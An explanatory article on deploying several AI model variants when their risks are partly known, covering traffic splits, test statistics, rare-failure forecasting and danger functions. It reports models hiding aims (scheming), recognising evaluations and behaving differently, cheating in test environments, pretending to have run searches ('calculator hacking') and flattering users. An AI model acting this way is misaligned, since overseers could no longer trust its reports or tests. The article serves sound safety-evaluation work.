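# Deploying several AI model variants when their risks are only partly known

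## What does it mean to deploy several variants of a model?

An AI developer about to release a language model, a program trained on text to answer requests in words or code, often has more than one candidate. Suppose it has two variants that both do what customers want. It has tested variant A for months, with outside experts looking for ways to make it misbehave. Variant B came out of a different training procedure a few weeks ago, and the developer has run only its standard tests on it. The developer can give everyone A, give everyone B, or use both at once, in which case it must also decide who gets which.

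Model variants are models that a developer could deploy for the same purpose but that differ in training or built-in safeguards. If a developer has two variants, A and B, and the evidence so far suggests that A is safer, then A is the apparently best model, meaning the variant with the lowest estimated risk. A may not be the safest, because it could have a fault that no test has revealed.

### Where variants come from

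The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first pretrain a base model on an enormous body of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the base model through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. After that, they combine the model with other components, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

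Variants can branch off at any of these points. Two pretraining runs on different data give two base models, but the developer has to pay for a second full run. It is much cheaper to post-train one base model twice, with different examples, rewards or written statements of the values and conduct the developer wants, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Two variants may also share all their training and differ only in the filter. Updates produce variants as well. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since the model's launch. At each update, OpenAI could choose between at least the old variant and the new one.

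Variants can differ by chance alone. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers gave each base model the same short further training five times, with the same data and settings, and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. The further training made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the five copies did not all get the same score. These scores measure how often a variant fails, not which requests it fails on. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among small models, variants of one base model share nearly all their weak points against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), while models from separate pretraining runs share fewer.

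### What a risk profile contains

A variant's risk profile describes, for each kind of harm, how often and how badly the variant fails or can be misused. It includes both frequency and severity because Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

The simplest risk is accidental failure, where a model causes harm that nobody wanted, for example by inventing a drug dose or writing code that deletes the wrong files. In misuse, the user wants to cause harm and the model supplies instructions or labour for it. The third risk is that a model has aims of its own. Training might leave it with a tendency to pursue something its developer never intended, and a capable model might hide that tendency by behaving well under test. Researchers call this scheming. It is the main concern of *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong,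 which supposes that a developer has many models and cannot rule out scheming in any of them.

These entries depend on different circumstances. The accident rate depends on what ordinary users ask, the misuse rate depends on who is trying to misuse the model and how hard they try, and a hidden aim may never show in an ordinary request. So a risk profile describes a variant in a particular use. In *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deployed language models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) make the related point that one should judge the whole policy by which a system handles requests, because the same model in different surroundings can call for a different system. They also separate failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from failures that one can only rank by severity, such as a dangerous clinical mistake. A developer can weigh the first kind against benefits.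 For the second, Abbas and colleagues cap the probability of failure, and no amount of usefulness justifies exceeding that cap.

A profile is only partly known when the developer has a range for each entry instead of a single number. For example, the developer's tests might suggest that A gives seriously harmful advice in between 2 and 6 of every million conversations, and B in between 1 and 20. B's range is wider because B has had less testing. More tests would narrow both ranges, but tests before release are an imperfect guide to what happens afterward, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". For a hidden aim, the developer's range is for the probability that the variant has the aim at all.

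When the rates are known only as ranges, the developer may choose the wrong variant. Decision theorists measure this by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. Suppose the developer gives everyone A, and the true rates are 5 harmful conversations per million for A and 2 for B. The regret is 3 per million. Splitting users evenly between A and B would have produced 3.5 per million, a regret of 1.5. If the true rates are instead 2 for A and 20 for B, giving everyone A carries no regret, while the even split produces 11 per million, a regret of 9.

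### Who gets which variant

Single deployment, which *The Case for Mixed Deployment* calls "pure deployment", means that all users get the same variant. Thousands of copies may be running at once, but they all share any fault in the variant. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on how odd this is by the standards of ordinary security: probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, while the copies of a given model are probably either all scheming or all innocent. If all the copies are scheming, safeguards that rely on most of the staff being honest won't work.

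A mixed deployment uses several variants at once for the same purpose, and there is more than one way to distribute them.

A random split assigns model variants to users or requests by chance. Every random split involves choosing what each random draw covers, such as one user or one reply. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested random selection with real users of the chat platform Chai. Some groups of users got a single model throughout. For another group, the system picked one of three models at random, with equal probability, to write each reply. The experiment measured engagement, using how much time people spent and whether they came back, and provides no evidence about safety.

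If the developer randomly assigns each user a variant, a faulty variant reaches only some people, but they get it every time. If the developer instead picks a variant at random for each request, almost everyone gets the faulty one occasionally. For example, when half of all requests go to a faulty variant B, a user who sends ten requests has about one chance in a thousand of never getting B. The average number of answers from B is the same under both methods. Choosing a variant for each request also lets variants affect one another, since each model in the Chai experiment based its reply on everything the others had written earlier in the conversation.

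With access tiers, a user's identity or verified purpose, rather than chance, determines which variant or safeguards they get. A vaccine laboratory might, after an identity check, get a variant that discusses pathogens more freely than the public one. Bengio and colleagues make a coarser distinction of this kind between deployment inside the company, to private customers and to the public. Unlike the groups in a random split, tiers contain different kinds of users. If the vaccine laboratory's variant produces fewer incidents than the public one, the cause could be the variant or the laboratory, and we can't tell which from the incident counts alone.

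In a staged deployment, the developer releases a variant to a small group of users and then to larger ones, deciding at each step whether to continue, stop or go back. Until the last step, the deployment is mixed, because everyone outside the group still has the old variant. After the last step, it is a single deployment again.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had elements of both. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company runs safety checks on a candidate and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new variant and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The April candidate combined several changes. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users whether or not they were right. Neither the usual evaluations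 nor the small user tests revealed the problem, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, and OpenAI released the update because the test results were good. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had a single default personality and 500 million users a week at the time, so there was no large group of users on another variant who would have avoided the fault. OpenAI later rolled the update back to the previous variant, which was still available.

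A developer can also sort requests by content. Abbas and colleagues imagine an assistant asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current return policy, and act on a customer's account. A cheap local model can rewrite the note, the lookup needs fresh evidence, and the account action may need a separate check or a person. A common form of sorting by content is the fallback, in which a safeguard flags a request and the system passes it to another, usually less capable, model. A random split ignores content, so it matches requests with abilities poorly, but it is useful for comparing variants because each one gets the same mix of requests on average.

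### A split is not an ensemble

In a random split, one model answers each request and the user sees that model's answer. In an ensemble, several models work on the same request and the system combines or compares their outputs. The literature does not use these terms consistently. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts routing a request to one model as an "ensemble before inference", alongside methods that merge the models' outputs word by word or compare their finished answers. The distinction in *RouterEval* (2025) is more useful for questions of risk. An ensemble has all the candidate models answer and then aggregates their answers, while routing picks one model beforehand.

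Lu and colleagues call their random picking an ensemble too, and they have a mathematical reason. If one of *N* models is picked at random, the probability of any given reply *r* is the average of the probabilities that the separate models assign to it:

P(*r*) = (1/*N*) × [P₁(*r*) + P₂(*r*) + … + P_N(*r*)]

However, averaging across variants does not filter out any replies. A dangerous reply that only one of three variants would write still reaches users, but a third as often as if that variant served everyone.

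A majority vote among variants can filter out a wrong answer from one of them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested this by putting medical questions to groups of three models and taking the majority's answer. Suppose that each of three variants gets 10% of such questions wrong, independently of the others, and that variants that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. A random split then passes on a wrong answer 10% of the time. A vote does so only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Voting requires running three models for each answer and being able to tell when two answers agree, which is easy with multiple choice and hard with an essay or a program. It also can't catch what the researchers called "synchronized failures", in which all three models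 picked the same wrong option.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A variant is faulty if it has some particular serious flaw. Suppose the developer thinks that A and B each have a 10% chance of being faulty, independently, so that finding the flaw in one would not change the probability that the other has it. Each variant receives half of the traffic.

The chance that both variants are sound is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 19%. The chance that both are faulty is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which leaves an 18% chance that exactly one is faulty and serves half of the traffic. The expected faulty share of traffic is therefore 0.18 × ½ + 0.01 × 1, or 10%. Deploying only A gives the same expected share, but with a 10% chance that all traffic is faulty and a 90% chance that none is.

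Independence is a strong assumption for two variants of one base model. Correlated failure means that variants fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. With two variants, the chance that at least one is faulty and the chance that both are add up to the sum of the separate probabilities, here 20%. Correlation therefore raises the chance that both are faulty and lowers the chance that at least one is by the same amount. At the limit, where B is faulty exactly when A is, both chances are 10%, the same as without the split.

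| Variants in use, with equal shares of traffic | Expected faulty share | At least one faulty | All faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (10%) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A and B (10% each), independent | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| A and B (10% each), always faulty together | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A (10%) and a riskier B (20%), independent | 15% | 28% | 2% |
| Five variants (10% each), independent | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |

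The expected amount of harm follows directly from the expected faulty share only if harm grows in proportion to that share. This is roughly true of bad tax advice, where each wrong answer does its own damage. Otherwise one also needs the danger function, which gives the probability or size of a harm for each share of traffic that faulty variants serve. The expected amount is also an average over people. In the earlier case, A causes harm in 2 conversations per million and B in 20. An even split averages 11 per million, which would satisfy a cap of 12, but half of the users face a rate of 20. Abbas and colleagues would not accept this, because they want caps on severe failures to hold for each affected group separately.

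For other harms, the developer should look at a probability instead of the average. If a single faulty variant can leak a company's secrets, the relevant probability is that at least one variant is faulty. If the developer needs one sound variant to fall back on, or to check the work of the others, it is the probability that all are faulty. According to *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, which draws the same distinction for scheming, deploying only the most trusted model gives the best chance that no model is scheming, and a mixed deployment gives the best chance that some are not. In the example with A and B at 10% each, going from one variant to two lowers the chance of having no faulty model from 90% to 81%, and raises the chance of having at least one sound model from 90% to 99%. Whether adding the second variant is worthwhile depends on which of these two chances determines the harm in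 question.

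## How much can testing reveal about a variant before release?

Before release, fault probabilities like those in the examples above come mostly from tests. A test here means sending one request to a variant and judging whether the reply was a failure. Developers can run a great many tests, but users will send far more requests, and this difference causes much of the difficulty.

### What a clean run of tests proves

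Suppose a variant fails on each request with probability *p*, and the developer gives it *n* requests, drawn independently from the kind that users will send. The chance that the variant passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. At some value of *p* it falls to 5%, and by convention statisticians treat anything above that value as ruled out:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

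*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure still has to allow for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't show it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) get a single best guess from such a count by adding half a failure to the number of failures and one to the number of tests. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the guess is about 1 in 6,000, a sixth of the 1 in 1,000 upper bound.

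The rule assumes that tests are independent, but developers often write groups of similar tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, used 7,725 harmful queries, made up of 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If a variant passed all 7,725, the rule would give a bound of about 1 in 2,600. But if paraphrases of one query always pass or fail together, the set amounts to only 309 independent tests, and the bound is about 1 in 100. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Since September 9, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has included a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

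Someone also has to notice the failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit was certain to catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, nearly seven times the rate that the rule of three would give. At 100 million conversations a day, a new kind just below that threshold could occur almost 3,000 times a day without having been found in the audit.

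### Telling two variants apart

Ranking variants takes far more tests than putting a bound on one. Suppose A fails in 1 of 10,000 requests and B in 2 of 10,000. If each variant gets *n* tests, the expected difference between their failure counts is 0.0001 × *n*. Chance makes that difference fluctuate, with a standard deviation of about √(0.0003 × *n*). For significance at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of seeing one that large (the test's power), the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, so 2.8 in all:

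0.0001 × *n* = 2.8 × √(0.0003 × *n*)

*n* = 2.8² × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

That is 235,000 tests for each variant, which would produce about 24 failures from A and 47 from B on average. Failures a hundred times rarer would require a hundred times as many tests.

These are realistic rates. Williams and colleagues had a model grade samples of ChatGPT traffic from four successive models in the GPT-5 series. They found these failures per 100,000 replies:

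| Kind of failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe replies on self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

By the same formula, a developer would need about 99,000 tests of each model to tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.4 on hate, and about 6 million of each on non-violent wrongdoing. The table also shows that there may be no single safest model. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on hate but better on violent wrongdoing, so their ranking depends on how much weight the developer gives each category.

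Developers need fewer tests if they choose requests that are likely to cause failures. If variant A fails on 10% of a hard set and variant B on 20%, about 200 tests each are enough to tell them apart. But the variant that fails less on hard requests may not fail less in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. On these, the failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, while the rate in real traffic barely changed.

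Williams and colleagues compared the Challenging Prompts set with a method they call deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with the current model, delete the last reply, have the candidate model write a new one, and count the failures. In 13 cases, the real rate of a failure later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in 7, which is about what chance would give.

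The simulation's estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated product and the real one, and OpenAI may be able to reduce those differences.

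### Picking the best of ten

If a developer tests many variants and releases the one with the best score, that score will overstate the variant's safety. Suppose ten variants each fail an average of once in 1,000 requests, and the developer tests each one 1,000 times. Each variant has a 37% chance of showing no failures (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or 99%. The developer will almost certainly find a variant with no failures, even though it is as risky as the other nine.

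Selection weakens the rule of three as well. If all ten variants instead fail 3 times in 1,000, each has only a 5% chance of a clean run, which is what the 95% in the rule means. But the chance that at least one of the ten has a clean run is 40%, and if the developer looks only at that one, it will conclude that the rate is below 3 in 1,000 when it isn't. The developer can correct for this by requiring 99.5% confidence for each variant instead of 95%, which raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. Alternatively, it can run new tests on the chosen variant that weren't used to choose it.

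Neither remedy improves the choice of variant much. Suppose one of the ten variants fails once in 5,000 requests, while the other nine fail once in 1,000. After 1,000 tests each, several variants will usually be tied at zero failures. If the developer picks at random among them, it gets the safest one about 22% of the time, compared with 10% if it picked without testing.

### Sharing one test budget

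A developer that deploys several variants has to divide its testing among them. If it can run 30,000 tests and runs them all on one variant without seeing a failure, it can put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on that variant's failure rate. If it splits the tests equally among three variants and sees no failures, the upper bound for each is about 1 in 3,300, because each has had only 10,000 tests.

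If the three variants will each serve a third of the traffic, the 30,000 clean tests together still bound their *average* failure rate at 1 in 10,000, because the chance of a clean run depends only on the sum of the three rates. The developer can therefore bound the expected number of failures as tightly as with a single variant, but can't tell from these tests how the failures are divided among the variants. All of them could be in one variant at three times the average rate, which matters a good deal to its users and to anyone looking for the weakest variant.

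### When evidence carries over

The developer would lose less if tests of one variant also gave evidence about the others. Companies already reason this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges that model's risk partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new concerning properties in it.

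The GPT-5 series gives some idea of how well such reasoning works, although its models are successive releases and may not be variants of one base model. Williams and colleagues tried a naive forecast that each failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Their simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. Across the three updates, about half of the rates for disallowed content changed by less than a factor of 1.5. But the rate for extremism rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from a very low level, and calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so no amount of testing GPT-5 would have revealed it.

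To use variant A's test results as evidence about a new variant B, a developer has to assume a limit on how much worse B could be. Suppose A has passed 30,000 tests and B only 3,000. B's own tests bound its failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If the developer is confident that B is at most five times as bad as A, A's tests give B a lower bound of 1 in 2,000. If B could be eighteen times as bad, A's tests bound B's rate at only about 1 in 560, so B's own tests are more informative.

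Whether a clean test result on one variant applies to the others depends on where the fault would come from. Variants of one base model learned mostly the same facts, so if careful tests show that one can't explain how to grow a pathogen, the others probably can't either, unless their further training added the knowledge. Refusals, honesty and habits of tool use come largely from post-training, which differs between variants, so a clean result on these is weaker evidence about the others. In the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier, even repeating the same short training with a different random seed changed the models' harmfulness scores. Finding a fault in one variant, though, is always a good reason to check the others for it.

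### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The methods so far record only whether a variant passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may pass an ordinary test by refusing a request that it would comply with once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, which in this example is 1 in 1,000.

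Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of eliciting harmful behavior, and a larger deployment will contain queries with even higher ones. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by roughly the same factor.

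For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 test queries, the cutoff for the top 1 in 100 is an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the cutoff for the top 1 in 1,000 is one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ *Q* falls from 6 to 4, a factor of ⅔. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 60, far higher than any found in testing.

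They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which turns the power law into a straight line when plotted against log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The justification is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three types, and for one of these, the Gumbel, the tail is a straight line on this plot. It is a conjecture that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, but the data mostly support it.

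From the line one can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one query produces a harmful output can be high even if each query is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, it is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological questions. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all settings. Low forecasts matter most for safety, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method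 that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

The experiments have limits that matter for a release decision. Most of them measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, although a smaller check with sampled answers also went well. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, and all the queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The line is also fitted to just ten points, so a different sample of test queries can change it a lot.

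A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten can't rank two variants whose rates differ by a factor of two. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their forecasts to choose which of two models, one cheap and one expensive, would find the more effective attack for the same money. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the true answers differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

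Later work has reduced the number of replies needed to measure rare events. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme replies, look for new prompts near those, and repeat. If each of five rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents 1 prompt in 100,000, and the researchers needed a total of as few as 200 replies to estimate such probabilities. They propose using this method to compare candidate models, since all of them can be tested on the same distribution of prompts. But they tested it on overlong and repetitive replies, and the probabilities varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They warn against treating the figures as rates in real use.

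### Tests that a model recognises

These calculations assume that a variant behaves in a test as it would with users. In *EvalDetectBench*, a project of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest in that family. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a similar question, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations than to the rates for traditional tests.

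A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For newer models, Anthropic has a judge examine readouts of the model's internal state and decide whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, and criticises Anthropic for not estimating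 how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people fear. OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their performance seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

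The evidence suggests that testing distorts some variants' behavior more than others', which matters to a developer comparing them because an equal distortion would leave their order unchanged. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. A sentence that no user would write had doubled the gap between the models, from 23 percentage points to 46. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing awareness of tests in 20% of cases to 80% during training, so even two variants from one training run could differ a great deal in how often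 they recognize a test.

A variant's ability to recognise tests does the most harm to tests for hidden aims. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a variant has a hidden aim, and a 90% chance that such a variant would recognise the tests and pass them all. If the variant passes every test, the probability that it has a hidden aim is still 9.1% (0.09 / 0.99). Running 30,000 tests instead of 300 would make little difference, because a variant that recognises one test will probably recognise the rest.

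### An interval for each risk

Testing gives the developer an interval for each entry in a variant's risk profile. The developer first calculates the interval from the number of failures, then widens it to account for differences between tests and real use. Suppose A has passed 30,000 simulated conversations and B has passed 3,000, which puts the upper bounds on their failure rates at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If past forecasts were usually within a factor of five of the truth, those bounds rise to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. At 100 million conversations a day, A could cause between zero and 50,000 failures a day, and B between zero and 500,000. More tests would lower both upper bounds, but the factor of five will shrink only if the tests become more like real use.

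Both intervals start at zero, so B could still be the safer variant. The tests show only that B's interval has a higher upper bound, and whether that justifies giving everyone A depends on how one chooses between intervals. Testing may barely narrow the interval for a hidden aim.

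## When does splitting users among variants reduce expected harm?

Suppose the developer has replaced each interval with a single best estimate of the probability that the variant is faulty. To decide whether to split users, the developer also has to know how the harm grows with the traffic that a faulty variant serves. A fault that reaches half of the users might do half as much harm as one that reaches everybody, but it might also do almost no harm or nearly as much as if it had reached everybody.

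### The danger function

Let *x* be the fraction of traffic that faulty variants serve. The danger function *F*(*x*) gives the expected harm. If the harm is a single catastrophe, *F*(*x*) is the probability that it happens. The examples below set *F*(0) = 0 and *F*(1) = 1, so they measure harm as a fraction of the expected harm when faulty variants serve all traffic.

With a single deployment, *x* can only be 0 or 1. An even split between two variants adds a third possibility, *x* = ½, for when one variant is faulty and the other is sound. Let *p* be the probability that each variant is faulty and *r* the probability that both are. The probability that exactly one is faulty is then 2(*p* − *r*), and the expected harm is:

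Single deployment: *p* × *F*(1)

Even split: 2(*p* − *r*) × *F*(½) + *r* × *F*(1)

Split minus single: (*p* − *r*) × [2*F*(½) − *F*(1)]

Since *r* can't be larger than *p*, the first factor in the last line is never negative, so the second determines the sign. The split reduces expected harm if *F*(½) is less than half of *F*(1), and increases it if *F*(½) is more than half.

If *F* is convex (its curve bends upward), each further percentage point of faulty traffic adds more harm than the one before. *F*(½) is then less than half of *F*(1), so the split reduces expected harm. If *F* is concave (its curve bends downward), each further point adds less harm than the one before, and the split increases expected harm. If *F* is linear, the split leaves expected harm unchanged.

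The same is true of any number of equally risky variants, with equal or unequal shares of the traffic. The faulty share *x* is an average over the variants, weighted by traffic, in which a faulty variant counts as 1 and any other as 0. If *F* is convex, then by Jensen's inequality *F*(*x*) is at most the same weighted average of the values *F*(1) and *F*(0). The expected value of that average is *p* × *F*(1), the expected harm from deploying a single variant. If *F* is concave, the inequality is reversed.

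### Two variants, four danger functions

In the earlier example, variants A and B each have an independent 10% chance of being faulty, so exactly one is faulty with probability 18% and both with probability 1%. If *F*(*x*) = *x*³, a faulty variant with half of the traffic produces an eighth of the full harm. Splitting users evenly therefore gives an expected harm of 0.18 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 1, or 3.25% of the full harm, compared with 10% if everyone gets A. The table repeats the calculation for other danger functions and for two changes to the example.

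| Danger function | A alone | Even split, independent | Even split, correlation 0.5 | Even split, B at 20%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ (convex) | 10% | 3.25% | 6.6% | 5.25% |
| *x* (linear) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| √*x* (concave) | 10% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Any faulty traffic is enough | 10% | 19% | 14.5% | 28% |

In the linear row, the split still makes the full harm less likely and half that harm more likely. A developer that considers one large disaster worse than two half its size should include that judgement in *F*, which makes *F* convex.

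A correlation of 0.5 between the two variants' faults raises the chance that both are faulty from 1% to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) and lowers the chance that exactly one is faulty from 18% to 9%. This halves the factor *p* − *r*, and therefore halves the gain in the cubic case and the loss in the concave ones. When the variants are equally risky, correlation can reduce the effect of a split to zero but can't reverse it. One has to measure how strongly real variants' faults are correlated.

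Splitting users can increase expected harm when one variant is riskier than the other. In the last column, B has a 20% chance of being faulty, and moving from A alone to an even split raises the expected faulty share of traffic from 10% to 15%. With a linear danger function, every user moved from A to B adds to the expected harm. With the cubic function, the even split still reduces expected harm, from 10% to 5.25%, and would do so as long as B's chance of being faulty was below about 44%. Giving A 60% of the traffic and B 40% lowers the harm slightly further, to 4.9%.

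If the cubic function *F*(*x*) = *x*³ were exactly right, adding even some very poor variants would reduce expected harm. For example, if B had a 50% chance of being faulty, giving it a quarter of the traffic would lower expected harm from 10% with A alone to 7.8%, because a faulty variant with that share would cause only 1.6% of the full harm. If it actually caused 10% of the full harm, expected harm would rise to 11.6%. A developer therefore has to know the danger function well at small shares before adding a riskier variant, but may have little evidence about it there.

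### Harm that begins at a threshold

Some danger functions are neither convex nor concave over their whole range, so whether splitting users reduces the risk can depend on the number of variants. Suppose each variant has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, and faulty variants cause no harm while they serve less than a third of the traffic but cause the full harm once they serve a third or more. Splitting users equally between two variants raises the risk of harm from 10% to 19%, because one faulty variant is enough to pass the threshold. With five equal variants, two must be faulty, and the risk is 8.1%. With ten, four must be faulty, and the risk is 1.3%.

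A threshold of this kind also appears in computer science, when a group of programs must agree even though some of them misbehave. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restates the classical result that if all *N* programs can communicate with one another and *B* of them misbehave, a method that guarantees agreement exists if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. Ten programs can therefore tolerate three bad ones but not four. In the study's tests, language models that had to reach a common decision sometimes failed to agree even when the number of misbehaving models was well below this limit. Models following ordinary prompts don't necessarily use a method that guarantees agreement, even when one exists.

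In other teams of models, one bad member is enough to do much of the damage. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites a finding by Wolf and colleagues (2025) that a single deceptive model wiped out the improvement gained by having several models contribute to a joint answer. Losing that improvement is far from a catastrophe. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, groups failed mostly by not reaching a decision, and less often by settling on a value that no honest member had proposed. The danger function for stalled work can therefore differ from the one for corrupted work, even in the same group of models.

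### Which harms have which shape

Total harm is close to linear in the share of bad systems when it consists of many separate small harms, such as bad tax advice. Expected harm is also linear when everything depends on a single decision. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* describes a developer that picks one of its AI systems at random to make such a decision, so the probability of catastrophe equals the proportion of systems that would betray the developer.

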